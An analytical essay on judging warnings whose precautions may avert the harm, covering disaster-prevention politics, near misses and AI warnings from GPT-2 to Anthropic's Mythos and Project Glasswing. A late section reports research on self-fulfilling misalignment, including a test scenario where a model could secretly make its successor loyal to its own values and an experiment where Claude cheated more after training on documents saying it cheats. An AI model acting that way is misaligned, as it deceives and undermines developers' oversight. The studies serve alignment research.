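| Voters cannot see how bad the disaster would have been otherwise | No test |

They did not test the last reason, the problem of the averted crisis. The result for shared relief suggests that it is not the whole explanation. Anyone can see a crew clearing fallen trees from a road without having to imagine what would otherwise have happened, yet voters did not seem to reward that either (though the estimate is imprecise). Perhaps they rewarded direct payments. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot be used to test whether people would reward prevention that paid them directly.

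### Approving of prevention beforehand

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenged this bleak view of voters. They argued that election results do not reveal what people want, because voters may like prevention but not hear about it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people who distrusted the government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

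They also described imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and some had refused to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 points for relief.

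People can express support in a survey without consequence, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums between 1990 and 2022 that state legislatures had put on the ballot and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all referendums that state legislatures put on the ballot over a similar period.

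Some of these votes came soon after a disaster, when support was probably unusually high. Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. In New Orleans, according to Healy and Malhotra, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The difference between the questions exaggerates the drop but probably doesn't explain all of it.

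The surveys and the election results may both be right, because they capture judgments made at different times. In a referendum, people vote on prevention before anyone knows whether they will need it. In the survey, the imaginary governors had already spent the money, but respondents did not learn what happened next. A real governor who raises taxes for flood defences may face voters after four dry years, when the defences look like a waste, and the survey did not cover that situation.

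Voters may have good reason to withhold credit in such a case. If they rewarded every politician who claimed to have prevented something, they would reward useless projects as well as good ones. Similarly, a scorer who accepts every claim of an averted crisis rewards forecasters with no skill.

### Disasters that almost happened

Psychologists have studied a related case, the near miss, in which a disaster was a real possibility but luck prevented it. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a house that trees happen to shield from a mudslide and a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city.

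People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen tend to feel safe and prepare less for the next threat, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to protect themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) examined this difference in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. The same night could be described as "the storm passed and no homes flooded," which encourages the first view, or "the water stopped an inch below the doors," which encourages the second.

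In an experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people had to decide how to respond to a hurricane threat. Those who had read about an earlier near miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read either nothing about the past or an account of a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic without changing their general appetite for risk. Expertise may do little to prevent this, since Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports similar behaviour among professional risk experts and the general public.

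It is reasonable to worry somewhat less after a near miss. Suppose a resident thinks that a certain kind of storm floods the street either 50% or 20% of the time, and finds both equally plausible. The resident's estimate of the risk is then 35%, and it should fall to about 32% after one such storm leaves the street dry. But if the street stayed dry because the city had raised the levee after a warning, that provides almost no evidence about the risk without the higher levee, and the resident's estimate of that risk should stay at about 35%.

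Organisations make a similar mistake. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes. This is a form of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. A manager who ignores a 20% chance of an explosion will usually avoid one and look sensible. By the same logic, an official who orders an evacuation because of a 40% chance of flooding will usually look foolish, even if the order was right. The near-miss research supports the manager example, but the evacuation example is an inference, because escaping harm by luck after taking a risk is different from escaping it after taking a precaution.

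Real near misses are harder to study than imaginary ones. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida as the hurricane approached in 2019. It never made landfall in Florida, and when the researchers questioned 255 of the same households some months later, people were less worried about flooding. People would be expected to worry less once no hurricane was approaching, whether or not the near miss had made them complacent. To isolate the effect of the near miss, the researchers would have needed to know how worried these people were before the storm formed, or to compare them with similar people it never threatened.

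### Trust after a false alarm

If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, averted crises that look like false alarms could do the same. The evidence for this effect is mixed.

Dillon describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in residents' decisions about whether to leave, and Dow and Cutter found no cry-wolf effect. This is reassuring about a single false alarm, but people might react differently after several.

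Californians seem to have been less cautious after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. According to *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, people who had come through it without much damage tended to assume that later threats would be limited too, which affected how they responded to aftershock warnings. They were generalizing too much from their own good luck, not reacting to a false alarm, since the earthquake had been real.

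Neither case tests what happens when a warning averts the danger. Evacuating South Carolina could not change the hurricane's path, and everyone could see that it had gone elsewhere. If a warning about reckless lending works, the public sees only that no bank failed. People might judge that forecaster more harshly because the danger was never visible, or more kindly if they know that supervisors stepped in.

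An experiment could separate these reactions fairly easily. Researchers could tell everyone that an engineer had warned of a flood and that the town stayed dry, and then give each of four groups a different explanation:

- The storm changed course by chance.
- The town raised its levee after the warning, and the water would have come over the old one.
- The engineer had misread the river data, and there had been no danger.
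- No explanation.

Everyone would then rate the engineer and say whether they would act on the next warning. The engineer should do equally badly in all four groups if people judge only by outcomes, but best in the second if they give credit for averted harm. The fourth group matters most in practice because the public often gets no reliable explanation of why a crisis did not happen.

The near-miss research also suggests that a forecaster could respond to a quiet year by describing how close the disaster came. This could work even for a forecaster who was wrong about the danger, so audiences should ask for physical evidence of it, such as a high-water mark above the old levee.

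### Why officials may prefer rescue

Federal spending shifted toward what voters rewarded. Healy and Malhotra calculated that relief rose from 11 cents per dollar of disaster damage before the 1988 election to 59 cents before the 2004 election. Over the same period, preparedness spending fell from 28 cents per dollar of relief to 5 cents, or to 1 cent excluding firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism.

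These figures do not prove that officials were chasing votes. In interviews, officials at FEMA, the federal emergency agency, gave Healy and Malhotra a slightly different explanation. Critics of the government's handling of Loma Prieta and of Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on its failure to help victims afterwards, so the agency shifted its attention to that. Few people would have known which preparations the agency had failed to make.

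Officials may also be wrong about what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators mistakenly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians with that belief have little reason to publicise their prevention work, so voters never hear of it and cannot reward it, which seems to confirm the belief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more in prevention.

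That advice depends on voters noticing. One encouraging case is Project Impact, a FEMA programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. The Democrats held the presidency, and between 1996 and 2000 their vote share changed by 1.9 points more in their favour in the counties that took part than elsewhere. FEMA chose the communities, so other differences between them and the rest of the country could explain the gap. Observers credited the programme with limiting damage from an earthquake near Seattle in February 2001, which struck on the day the Bush administration cancelled the programme.

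### Why forecasters may stay silent or exaggerate

Claims about forecasters' incentives rest more on reasoning than on measurement. Suppose an audience blames a forecaster for every warning that no crisis follows and for every crisis that comes without a warning, and that nobody responds unless the forecaster warns them. A forecaster who cares only about avoiding blame will then warn when the risk of a crisis without a response exceeds a threshold that depends on how much the response would reduce that risk.

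| Blame for a missed crisis | Warn if nobody would respond | Warn if the response would avert half the crises | Warn if it would avert all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for a false alarm | Above 50% | Above 67% | Never |
| Twice as much | Above 33% | Above 40% | Above 50% |
| Five times as much | Above 17% | Above 18% | Above 20% |

In the top row, the forecaster whose warnings always prevent the crisis has the strongest reason to say nothing, because a warning is certain to look false, while the forecaster is blamed for silence only if the crisis comes. The distortion nearly disappears in the bottom row, where the audience punishes missed crises so heavily that the forecaster warns even when the risk of a crisis is fairly low. This may be why some professions seem to warn too much. For example, the managers who ordered computer repairs before 2000 had far more to fear from a computer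 failure than from a wasted budget.

A forecaster who does not want to stay silent can hedge by saying that "risks are rising and bear watching." This sounds like a warning if a crisis follows and commits the forecaster to very little if none does. But officials can't tell from it how much they should spend on prevention.

Forecasters are tempted to exaggerate when their audience has stopped listening, as Zvi Zamir's critics in Israel did after the May 1973 alert. Suppose officials act only if they think the risk is above 30%, and they have learned from past alarms to halve any number a forecaster announces. A forecaster who believes the risk is 40% must then announce more than 60% to get a response. If the response prevents the crisis, the inflated number looks even worse than 40% would have. Officials may then discount the next warning more heavily, and the forecaster would have to exaggerate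 further to persuade them to act.

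## The record of warnings about dangerous AI capabilities

AI companies are unusual forecasters because they carry out much of the response to their own warnings. They can test a model before anyone outside sees it, they warn the public about what it might do, and they decide whether to release it. They also sell the products they warn about.

Four well-known warnings were about fake text in 2019, election deepfakes in 2024, biological weapons in 2025 and hacking in 2026. GPT-2, the model behind the 2019 warning, turned out to be fairly harmless, and the fears about the 2024 elections were mostly wrong. Nobody can yet score the other two with confidence, although there is far more evidence about hacking than about biological weapons.

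### GPT-2 and its staged release

*Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and published a much smaller version instead. The company gave no probability or date for misuse, so the warning was more a reason for caution than a forecast.

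OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the full model on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

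By August OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions of GPT-2 it had released, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Its partners had found that the model's text could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect. Five other groups had reproduced the full model, though some also chose to release theirs in stages.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November, and no wave of misuse followed. This warning is the easiest of the four to score because the release showed what happened once the model was no longer withheld. The risk was probably low all along. The nine-month delay may have given people time to prepare, but if the model's text was still very hard to detect, it is difficult to see what preparation made it safe.

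The announcement may have been early if it was a warning about language models in general. Later models write far better, and people use them for fraud and propaganda. OpenAI's phrase "the technology" could refer to one model or to language models in general, and on the general reading the warning, like Zamir's alarm in May 1973, looks more accurate the longer a scorer waits. But OpenAI's decision concerned one model, so the warning should be judged by what that model would have done. By that test it was wrong, though waiting nine months did little harm and may still have been sensible given what anyone knew in February 2019.

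### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk the world faced. It added that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". The next month 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord to help detect and label deceptive AI content about that year's elections. Such content includes deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI.

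In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case of AI use that WIRED had collected from elections around the world. They estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI. They had an interest in the result because they had predicted that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse". According to Schneier's summary in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, they found that half of the uses were not deceptive and that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the demand for misinformation mattered more than the supply.

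Some evidence suggests that precautions helped. In January 2024 a political consultant paid a New Orleans street magician to fake a phone message in President Biden's voice. The fake took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and that the stunt stood out partly because nobody repeated it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and others who make such content often keep their use of AI obvious to limit the legal and reputational risks. If so, the threat of punishment prevented some deception.

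Kapoor and Narayanan's sample cannot show how much the precautions helped. It contains only fakes that someone made and someone else noticed, so it would miss a consultant who read about the $6 million fine and dropped a similar plan. But if, as they argue, a forger could make much the same thing cheaply with ordinary editing software, restricting AI would not have stopped many forgeries. PolitiFact also quotes Schneier's view that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to hurricanes. The 2024 warnings were mostly wrong, though perhaps a few of the fakes they predicted were averted.

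That verdict does not carry over to the US midterms of November 2026. AI video tools had improved a great deal by then, and the argument about cost depends on how easily someone could have made the same fake without AI. Scoring those elections would require a new case-by-case count.

### Safeguards against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards to keep it from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the danger threshold in its own policy, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat the system as though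 it could.

Both companies were open about their uncertainty, and neither predicted an attack, so the absence of one cannot prove either of them wrong. It is also weak evidence about whether the models are dangerous, because such attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a major biological attack is 1% a year without AI, and that models without safeguards would raise it to 3%. A year with no attack is then 99% likely if the models are harmless and 97% likely if they are dangerous. Even 34 consecutive years without an attack would be only about twice as likely if the models were harmless as if they were dangerous. If the models have safeguards, someone defending the warnings would expect no attack anyway.

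Anthropic still had such safeguards a year later. Its Claude Fable 5 model passes certain biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This shows that the company was still worried, but doesn't show that the worry was justified.

Some newer warnings are even harder to test. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Senator Maggie Hassan as saying that if Congress does not act, it is a question of "when — not if" somebody will use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. Her warning is conditional, which improves on a flat prediction, but she gives no date and doesn't say what would happen if Congress did act. A chatbot that will plan an attack has weak safeguards, but the plan may not work.

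No one can yet tell whether the warnings about AI and biological attacks are correct, and counting attacks may never settle the question. Uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without a model's help, would give an answer sooner.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities" (flaws that let an attacker into a system). Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and said the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be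 severe".

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had comparable tools. The company also promised up to $100 million in free use.

The announcement combined a claim about what the model could do, which outsiders could check, with a claim about what might follow. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up in a field where performance was already improving quickly. But the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

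Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Its ability to find flaws was harder to judge. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found as many flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI thought the practical gain was probably in fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

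Counts of the flaws that people have since fixed vary widely by source. The first two rows below are Anthropic's figures, as reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The other two come from a critic, Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| What the count covers | Period in 2026 | Result |
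|---|---|---|
| Verified flaws found through Glasswing | April to July | At least 129,000 |
| Further verified flaws in open-source software | April to October | 5,500 |
| Findings on Anthropic's public list for open-source software | Up to 2 November | 37,966, with 217 marked as fixed |
| Published flaws credited to Anthropic | Up to 9 November | 442, with 2 exploited by attackers |

Garrity called the 217 fixes "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replied that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs in its own products never reaches the public list. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that all 129,000 flaws found were repaired. Anthropic based that number on a survey of some of its partners.

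Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, were much slower. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

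The same progress report said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet developed such safeguards. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release.

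The apparently abrupt reversal may simply reflect a decision to accept less precise safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards send risky requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that some legitimate scientific and security work would go there too. The Hacker News describes a later test of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 50 simulated hacking tasks. The model's ordinary safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt, while without safeguards it completed 34. These safeguards therefore block a real ability, at least when users don't try to get round them.

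Unlike the full release of GPT-2, the release of Fable 5 did not show how great the risk would be without safeguards, because Fable 5 came with them. Anthropic was largely right about its model's ability to exploit flaws, but the evidence on the model's ability to find them is mixed. It is undecided whether Anthropic was right about the danger.

### What a quiet year would show

A year without a major attack on the software that Glasswing's partners scanned would not be evidence that the patching worked or that the threat was overstated, because either would explain the lack of attacks about equally well.

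| Observation | If patching averted attacks | If the threat was overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Few attacks on software that partners scanned and patched | Likely | Likely |
| A rise in AI-assisted attacks on similar software that nobody scanned | Likely | Unlikely |
| Attackers using the published flaws on computers without the patch | Common | Rare |
| Much more damage after someone releases a comparable model without safeguards | Likely | Unlikely |

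Garrity's count supports the critics on the third row. Once a flaw is public, attackers can look for unpatched computers, yet they had exploited only 2 of the 442. Some of the flaws published that autumn may yet be exploited, because the median delay between publication and exploitation, among flaws that attackers do exploit, was 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The count also leaves out flaws that the partners repaired in private, which may include the ones attackers would have wanted most.

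Sceptics also cited the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which caused no catastrophe, as evidence for the last row, but GPT-5.5 was not really comparable to Mythos Preview. Although it matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score. On Epoch's own index, GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of the trend.

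In October 2026, a researcher working with an OpenAI model found PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, which is used by about 70% of websites whose programming language is known. Ward (2026), in *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*, writes that attacks had begun before the patch came out. Finland took government websites offline. Lake (2026), in *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, counted PHP2Shell among a wave of incidents that month in which AI had given attackers an advantage.

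PHP2Shell shows that AI can find flaws that matter to almost everyone, but it is hard to score because the flaws had existed since at least 2012 and attackers could have learned of them in two ways. If the attackers found them independently, the researcher's AI model helped the defenders catch up. If word leaked while people were preparing the patch, the search for flaws helped cause the attacks.

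Within six days in November, Microsoft 365 went down, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide, customers of two large banks could not reach their money, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network. Marcus (2026) argued in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* that AI appeared to be partly responsible. But no company or agency called any of the four incidents an attack, and several blamed updates or maintenance. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that the incidents were connected.

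The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth proposed that AI may have led to the outages without an attack, by finding flaws so quickly that companies have to rush out updates, which then break things. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress much the same. If the report is right, the response to the danger caused the outages, so they should not count as a hit. Schularick and colleagues think central banks trigger crises in a similar way when they raise interest rates in a boom.

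The total number of published flaws is no better as a score. It passed 100,000 in November, more than double the figure for all of 2025, but Lichtenberg cites a recount that found the number needing urgent patches had not grown much. The records also don't show which flaws AI found.

### Repeated hype or sensible precaution?

Critics can point out that OpenAI withheld a model as dangerous in 2019 and released it nine months later, and that Anthropic withheld one for the same reason in 2026 and released another of the same class after nine weeks. Both announcements also advertised how powerful the company's product was, and outsiders had to take much of what the companies claimed on trust. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected the claims were "overhyped" and complained that nobody else could evaluate the model.

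Glasswing could also win Anthropic customers. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. If no disaster comes, Anthropic can say Glasswing prevented one, which makes the warning hard to falsify.

The commercial argument is weaker than it looks, because keeping a product off the market loses sales as well as attracting attention. The critics have interests too, since VulnCheck sells information about software flaws. Eleven days before the Mythos announcement, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported a similar warning from three prominent security experts outside the AI companies. Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos thought AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. They may gain from fear of hacking, but not from making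 Anthropic's model look impressive.

The complaint that the claims are unfalsifiable is fair for a phrase like "could be severe", but less fair for the conditional warning Anthropic gave in May. Anthropic wrote that if someone released a similarly capable model without strong safeguards, almost anyone would soon find it dramatically cheaper and easier to exploit flawed software. If such a model comes out and hacking gets no easier within a year or so, the warning will have been wrong.

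Defenders of the precautions can cite the flaws themselves as evidence, like the bad loans in the example of the bank that raised new capital. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports about radare2, a program the author maintains as a hobby. The author had already fixed every bug that an OpenAI tool had found, yet could not spot a single false positive among the 372 reports.

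The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Anthropic's scanning service later produced 34 more reports. By November, the maintainers had concluded that 19 of these did not describe vulnerabilities and that six described minor ones, with nine still to assess.

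Fixing a genuine flaw averts an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw before somebody else repaired it. More than 1,600 findings on Anthropic's list were duplicates, and Garrity counts these against the project because other people may find and fix a flaw while Anthropic's report is waiting. But if other people can find the same flaws, attackers probably can too. The duplicates therefore make the danger more believable and also reduce the credit Glasswing deserves for removing it.

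Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom some had called too alarmist about Mythos, put the chance that people had overstated its cyber abilities at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. That seems about right for its ability to find flaws but too sceptical about its ability to exploit them. The charge of hype fits GPT-2 much better, because OpenAI eventually released the full model it had withheld and little happened.

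### Which warnings people remember

Both sides argue from a few famous cases, which make a poor sample. To measure one source of the distortion, Ward counted the stories that national news outlets ran in the eight days after each of 25 major cyber events. He did the same for a patch that the Apache Software Foundation released in March 2017, which none of the outlets he tracked reported. Two months later, attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax, which had not installed the patch, and stole personal data on 147 million Americans. Coverage of that breach made up a median of 16 of every 1,000 stories. Of the 5,610 stories that four large outlets published in the eight days after PHP2Shell became public in October 2026, nine mentioned it or that week's other major flaws.

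If companies had installed the Apache patch in time, hardly anyone would have heard of it. The public completely forgets averted attacks of this kind, so they help neither side. But a warning from a famous company is itself news, so people remember it even if nothing follows.

An invented example shows how far memory can bend the record. Suppose AI companies issue 100 warnings and harm follows 20 of them.

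- Supporters remember 16 of the 20 warnings that harm followed, but only 16 of the 80 that nothing followed. To them, half of all warnings seem to come true.
- Critics remember 40 of the 80 that nothing followed. They also remember the harms, but have forgotten that anybody warned of them in all but two cases. To them, about 5% of warnings seem to come true.

The true figure is 20%, and neither group has invented anything. Comparing examples would not help the two groups, since each would supply more of what it already remembers. They would need a list of warnings drawn up before the outcomes were known.

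The record also depends on what people can count. Poireault (2026) reported Garrity's figure of 217 in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* because it was public. Reporters can't write a similar story about repairs that companies made in private, however many there were.

### Can warnings teach AI systems to misbehave?

Some warnings about AI may help bring about what they predict, and in hacking the link is direct. Ward notes that AI can now work out from a patch which flaw it repairs and how to exploit it, so anyone can use a public fix to learn how to attack computers that do not yet have it.

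Warnings about dangerous AI might help produce the behavior they describe. Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it from the internet, and some of that text describes AI systems that lie, seek power or resist being shut down. A model that then acts as an AI assistant might imitate those systems. Alex Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, called this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing aims the developers did not intend. Turner wanted to avoid the "dark irony" of creating evil AI because some people had worried that AI would be evil.

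Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model that differed only in their training text about AI, then asked each to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of written scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to its own values. The researchers had written training documents to match some scenarios, and used the rest to test whether any effect would spread to situations those documents didn't cover.

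| Training text | Bad choices, matching scenarios | Bad choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The third row is the most relevant to the worry about warnings, and its effect is small. The extra documents made up about 1% of the training text, far more than any one author could contribute, yet they raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points and had no effect on the new scenarios. A model answering at random would make the bad choice half the time, so a rate of 51% is no sign of a settled preference for misbehaviour.

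Removing text about AI made a bigger difference, but Tice and colleagues removed news, fiction and general discussion along with the warnings, so the result cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the warnings. They flagged about 9% of the main training data, including anything about villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Developers also train models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has been trained on many examples of it, though they also found that other ways of adding such text caused a lasting increase in bad behaviour. The model trained on extra examples of good behaviour still did better than the ordinary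 one. When both were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made bad choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic had a similar result. Researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying that it often cheats on its tasks, and it then cheated more. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* stresses that even simple further training removed most of the effect. The group has an interest in the matter because it wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI turns against people. Tice and colleagues based their scenario about the successor on a passage from *AI 2027*. But the group's argument that a single story is a tiny fraction of the training text is consistent with the small effect that Tice and colleagues measured.

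Even Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, and did not want pessimists to keep quiet. Turner would prefer that developers change what their models are trained on, which is also much easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing the danger.

Warnings could also affect people. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* collects suggestions of this kind, including a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the belief in inevitable doom is both false and self-fulfilling. Someone who thinks nothing can prevent a catastrophe has little reason to try. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and it would be harder to study than the effect on models, because researchers cannot raise one group of people with warnings and another without them.

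## AI capability tests as watched indicators

Many warnings about AI begin with a test. Before releasing a model, a developer might have it attack a practice computer network or answer questions about growing viruses, and count how often it succeeds. The score is an indicator, like credit growth in banking. It shows how close a danger may be, but not how much harm will follow. Developers act on the score, so its link with harm can weaken in much the same ways as the link between credit growth and bank failures.

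AI developers have a big advantage over bank supervisors because they can test a model both with and without its safeguards, while supervisors can't observe the same banking system both with and without an intervention. A pre-mitigation test measures what a model can do before its developer applies safeguards, so it gets closer to the risk without intervention than most of the evidence from finance does. But it measures only ability, and harm also depends on who would have used that ability and how well their targets were defended.

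### From a score to a safeguard

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies for dangerous models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. To apply one, its staff work out how somebody might use a model to cause harm and choose tests that can safely stand in for the harmful act. They also try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation, because a weak test could miss a dangerous ability. They then judge whether the model has reached the level. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) presents separate assessments for weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and has another chapter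 on how well the safeguards against misuse work.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement as well as test scores, and developers often add safeguards before they are sure, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for biological risks in 2025. A list of models with extra safeguards may therefore include some that had not crossed a threshold.

If developers apply safeguards to every model that scores highly on a capability test, people evaluating the test's warnings have no high-scoring models without safeguards to learn from. The same problem arises when a government responds to every severe alarm.

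### What the Kimi scores show

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) explains that once copies of an open-weight model have spread, its developer has less power to monitor it or update its safeguards. Any lasting protection has to be part of the model itself.

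The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot trained it further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For each flaw, the model got the source code, the finished program, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The table combines Maier's account with figures from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

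| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

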